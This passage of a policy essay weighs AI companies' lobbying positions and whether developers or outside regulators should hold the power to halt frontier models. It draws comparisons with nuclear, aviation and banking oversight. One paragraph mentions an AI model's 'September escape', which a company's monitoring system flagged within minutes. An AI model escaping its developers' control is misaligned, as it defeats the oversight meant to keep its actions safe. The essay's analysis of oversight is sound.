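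It is harder to explain why Anthropic asked for less in 2024 than in 2023, since the evidence of danger had not weakened. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had struggled with its own safety framework in the meantime, which was new evidence about regulation. Amodei gave another reason in June 2026, when he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". On this account, his view of what was needed changed less than his view of what politicians would accept. Asking for what seems politically possible is a reasonable way to lobby, but it means that a company's requests don't reliably show what it believes is needed.

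The draft bill is the hardest to explain. Anthropic was still offering it to congressional offices in September, the same month Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. The FRONTIER Act would have bound every leading American developer and given the government more power to stop a release. If Anthropic had only been waiting for its rivals to be under the same rule, it would have had good reason to support a bill at least that strong.

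Distrust of the enforcer would explain the draft's main features, which are a judge who owes the government no deference and a short list of imminent catastrophes. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the court's role by saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Hashim quoted a harsher version from Mowshowitz, who said Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

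This distrust predates the Trump administration's attacks on the company. Anthropic raised similar objections in 2024, when California's Democratic government would have held the power. The objections could reflect a consistent principle that no government should act without limits, or they could mean that Anthropic approves of outside control until a particular authority is about to receive it. Observers could not distinguish the second possibility from strategic positioning.

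The five principles of November help to separate these explanations. Amodei dropped the requirement for a judge's ruling and asked for an administrative process, although the administration that had banned Anthropic's products was still in office. If fear of that administration had been decisive, he would be expected to have kept the requirement. But he was again writing an outline with no bill attached, and Anthropic has generally made its boldest requests at that stage. Its conduct once a committee starts drafting a bill will be much better evidence.

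### Acts that cost the companies something

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader. But Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan, and neither had an obvious reason to help Anthropic stay ahead. They may have hoped to spend less on competing or to keep smaller competitors from catching up, or they may have shared Amodei's fears.

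Publicity alone is unlikely to explain some of the companies' decisions, because a company that cared only about appearances would have looked for something less expensive. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed a training run even though no accident had forced it to.

Restraint can also be profitable. Customers who depend on a model want to know that it is safe, and Anthropic's shares rose when it paused the release of new advanced models. The net cost of restraint is therefore uncertain.

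Even a very costly pause mainly shows that a company takes the danger seriously. It reveals little about whether the company would accept a pause ordered by someone else, because the company made the decision itself. Anthropic's support for strong state bills is more relevant, as is the letter in which it told Governor Newsom that courts should be able to block risky models. Both made it more likely that an outsider could one day stop Anthropic, which strategic positioning does not predict. However, Anthropic sent the letter after two weeks of criticism over the draft, so embarrassment may also have been a motive.

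### Why motives are hard to infer

A company can oppose a bill for innocent reasons. Suppose a senator thinks Calder, the invented company, is equally likely to be sincere or positioning itself. She expects a positioning company to oppose nine in ten bills that would let an outsider stop its models. She expects a sincere one to oppose five in ten, because many bills have serious drafting flaws. If Calder opposes one of these bills, the chance that it is positioning itself rises from 50% to about 64%, which is far from proof.

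Whether Calder offers an alternative to the bill with the same power matters more. Suppose eight in ten companies that are positioning offer no such alternative when they oppose a bill, compared with two in ten sincere ones. If Calder offers none, the chance that it is positioning rises to about 88%. OpenAI's response to SB 1047 resembles this case. The percentages depend on the senator's guesses, but an alternative would be informative under most plausible ones.

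A company may also have no single motive. Amodei had not read the draft that his policy staff showed to Congress, and Brockman's political donations were personal. When an executive's essay differs from a lobbyist's text, the essay is better evidence of what the executive believes, and the text is better evidence of what the company would accept in a negotiation.

Outsiders see only part of that negotiation. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. A congressional staff member told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and others thought large companies had the most influence over those associations. A company can therefore support a bill in its own name while its trade association lobbies against the bill.

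The available evidence is also uneven. The public knows about Anthropic's draft because somebody leaked it, and about OpenAI's European white paper because a journalist requested it from officials. Google, Meta and Microsoft may have circulated similar texts that have stayed private, so Anthropic and OpenAI do not necessarily have the worst records just because theirs are the most exposed.

### The argument that companies know best

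Companies might deserve to keep the decision to halt, whatever their motives. Their staff know the models better than any official and can act faster. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September escape within minutes, while a government agency would have needed longer just to understand the report. Amodei has acknowledged the broader point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh benefits and drawbacks well.

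*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups besides AI companies would also try to capture a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health companies and many others, who might press an agency to hold back a safe model that competes with them. This is a good reason to let an agency block models only for a few severe risks, as Amodei proposed in June.

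Nuclear regulation addresses the argument about speed, because operators can shut down a reactor in seconds without asking the government first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can order a shutdown itself. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI's staff would still have stopped the September run themselves, but an outside body would have decided whether the repairs were good enough to restart on 1 October.

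In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Cimino cited nuclear law as a precedent for displacing state rules. The comparison weakens the case for Anthropic's draft, because Congress limited the states' control over nuclear safety but gave a federal agency the power to refuse a licence, and the draft contained no such power.

Aviation shows how an agency can rely on a company's knowledge, and how this can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. It relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it approved the 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The agency was slower than most foreign regulators to ground the aircraft. But once it did, Boeing could not declare its own repairs sufficient, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

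*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns of the same dependence in AI. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the companies the rules would cover. The paper treats this as a danger of hasty regulation. It is also a reason to give governments their own experts, as Wei and colleagues recommend, because leaving the decision with the companies would make the public even more dependent on them.

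Bank supervision shows that outside control can be fast but also weak. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and officials closed it the next morning. They could act quickly because the law had already given them the power and a procedure. But supervisors had known about some of the bank's problems for more than a year and had not forced it to fix them in time. Courts can also act quickly. Mowshowitz pointed out that the US labor secretary can obtain a temporary court order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer.

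An AI regulator would start with less evidence than any of these agencies. Aircraft and reactor engineers have decades of accident records and agreed tests, while METR and Anthropic could not agree in 2026 on how to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Waiting for better evidence may mean waiting for a disaster, as Birhane and colleagues illustrate with thalidomide, a drug that harmed thousands of babies before governments tightened their rules on testing. With such poor evidence, an agency would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but a company has to decide on the same evidence and loses money if it stops. The lack of agreed tests therefore supports short, reviewable orders more than it supports leaving every decision with the developer.
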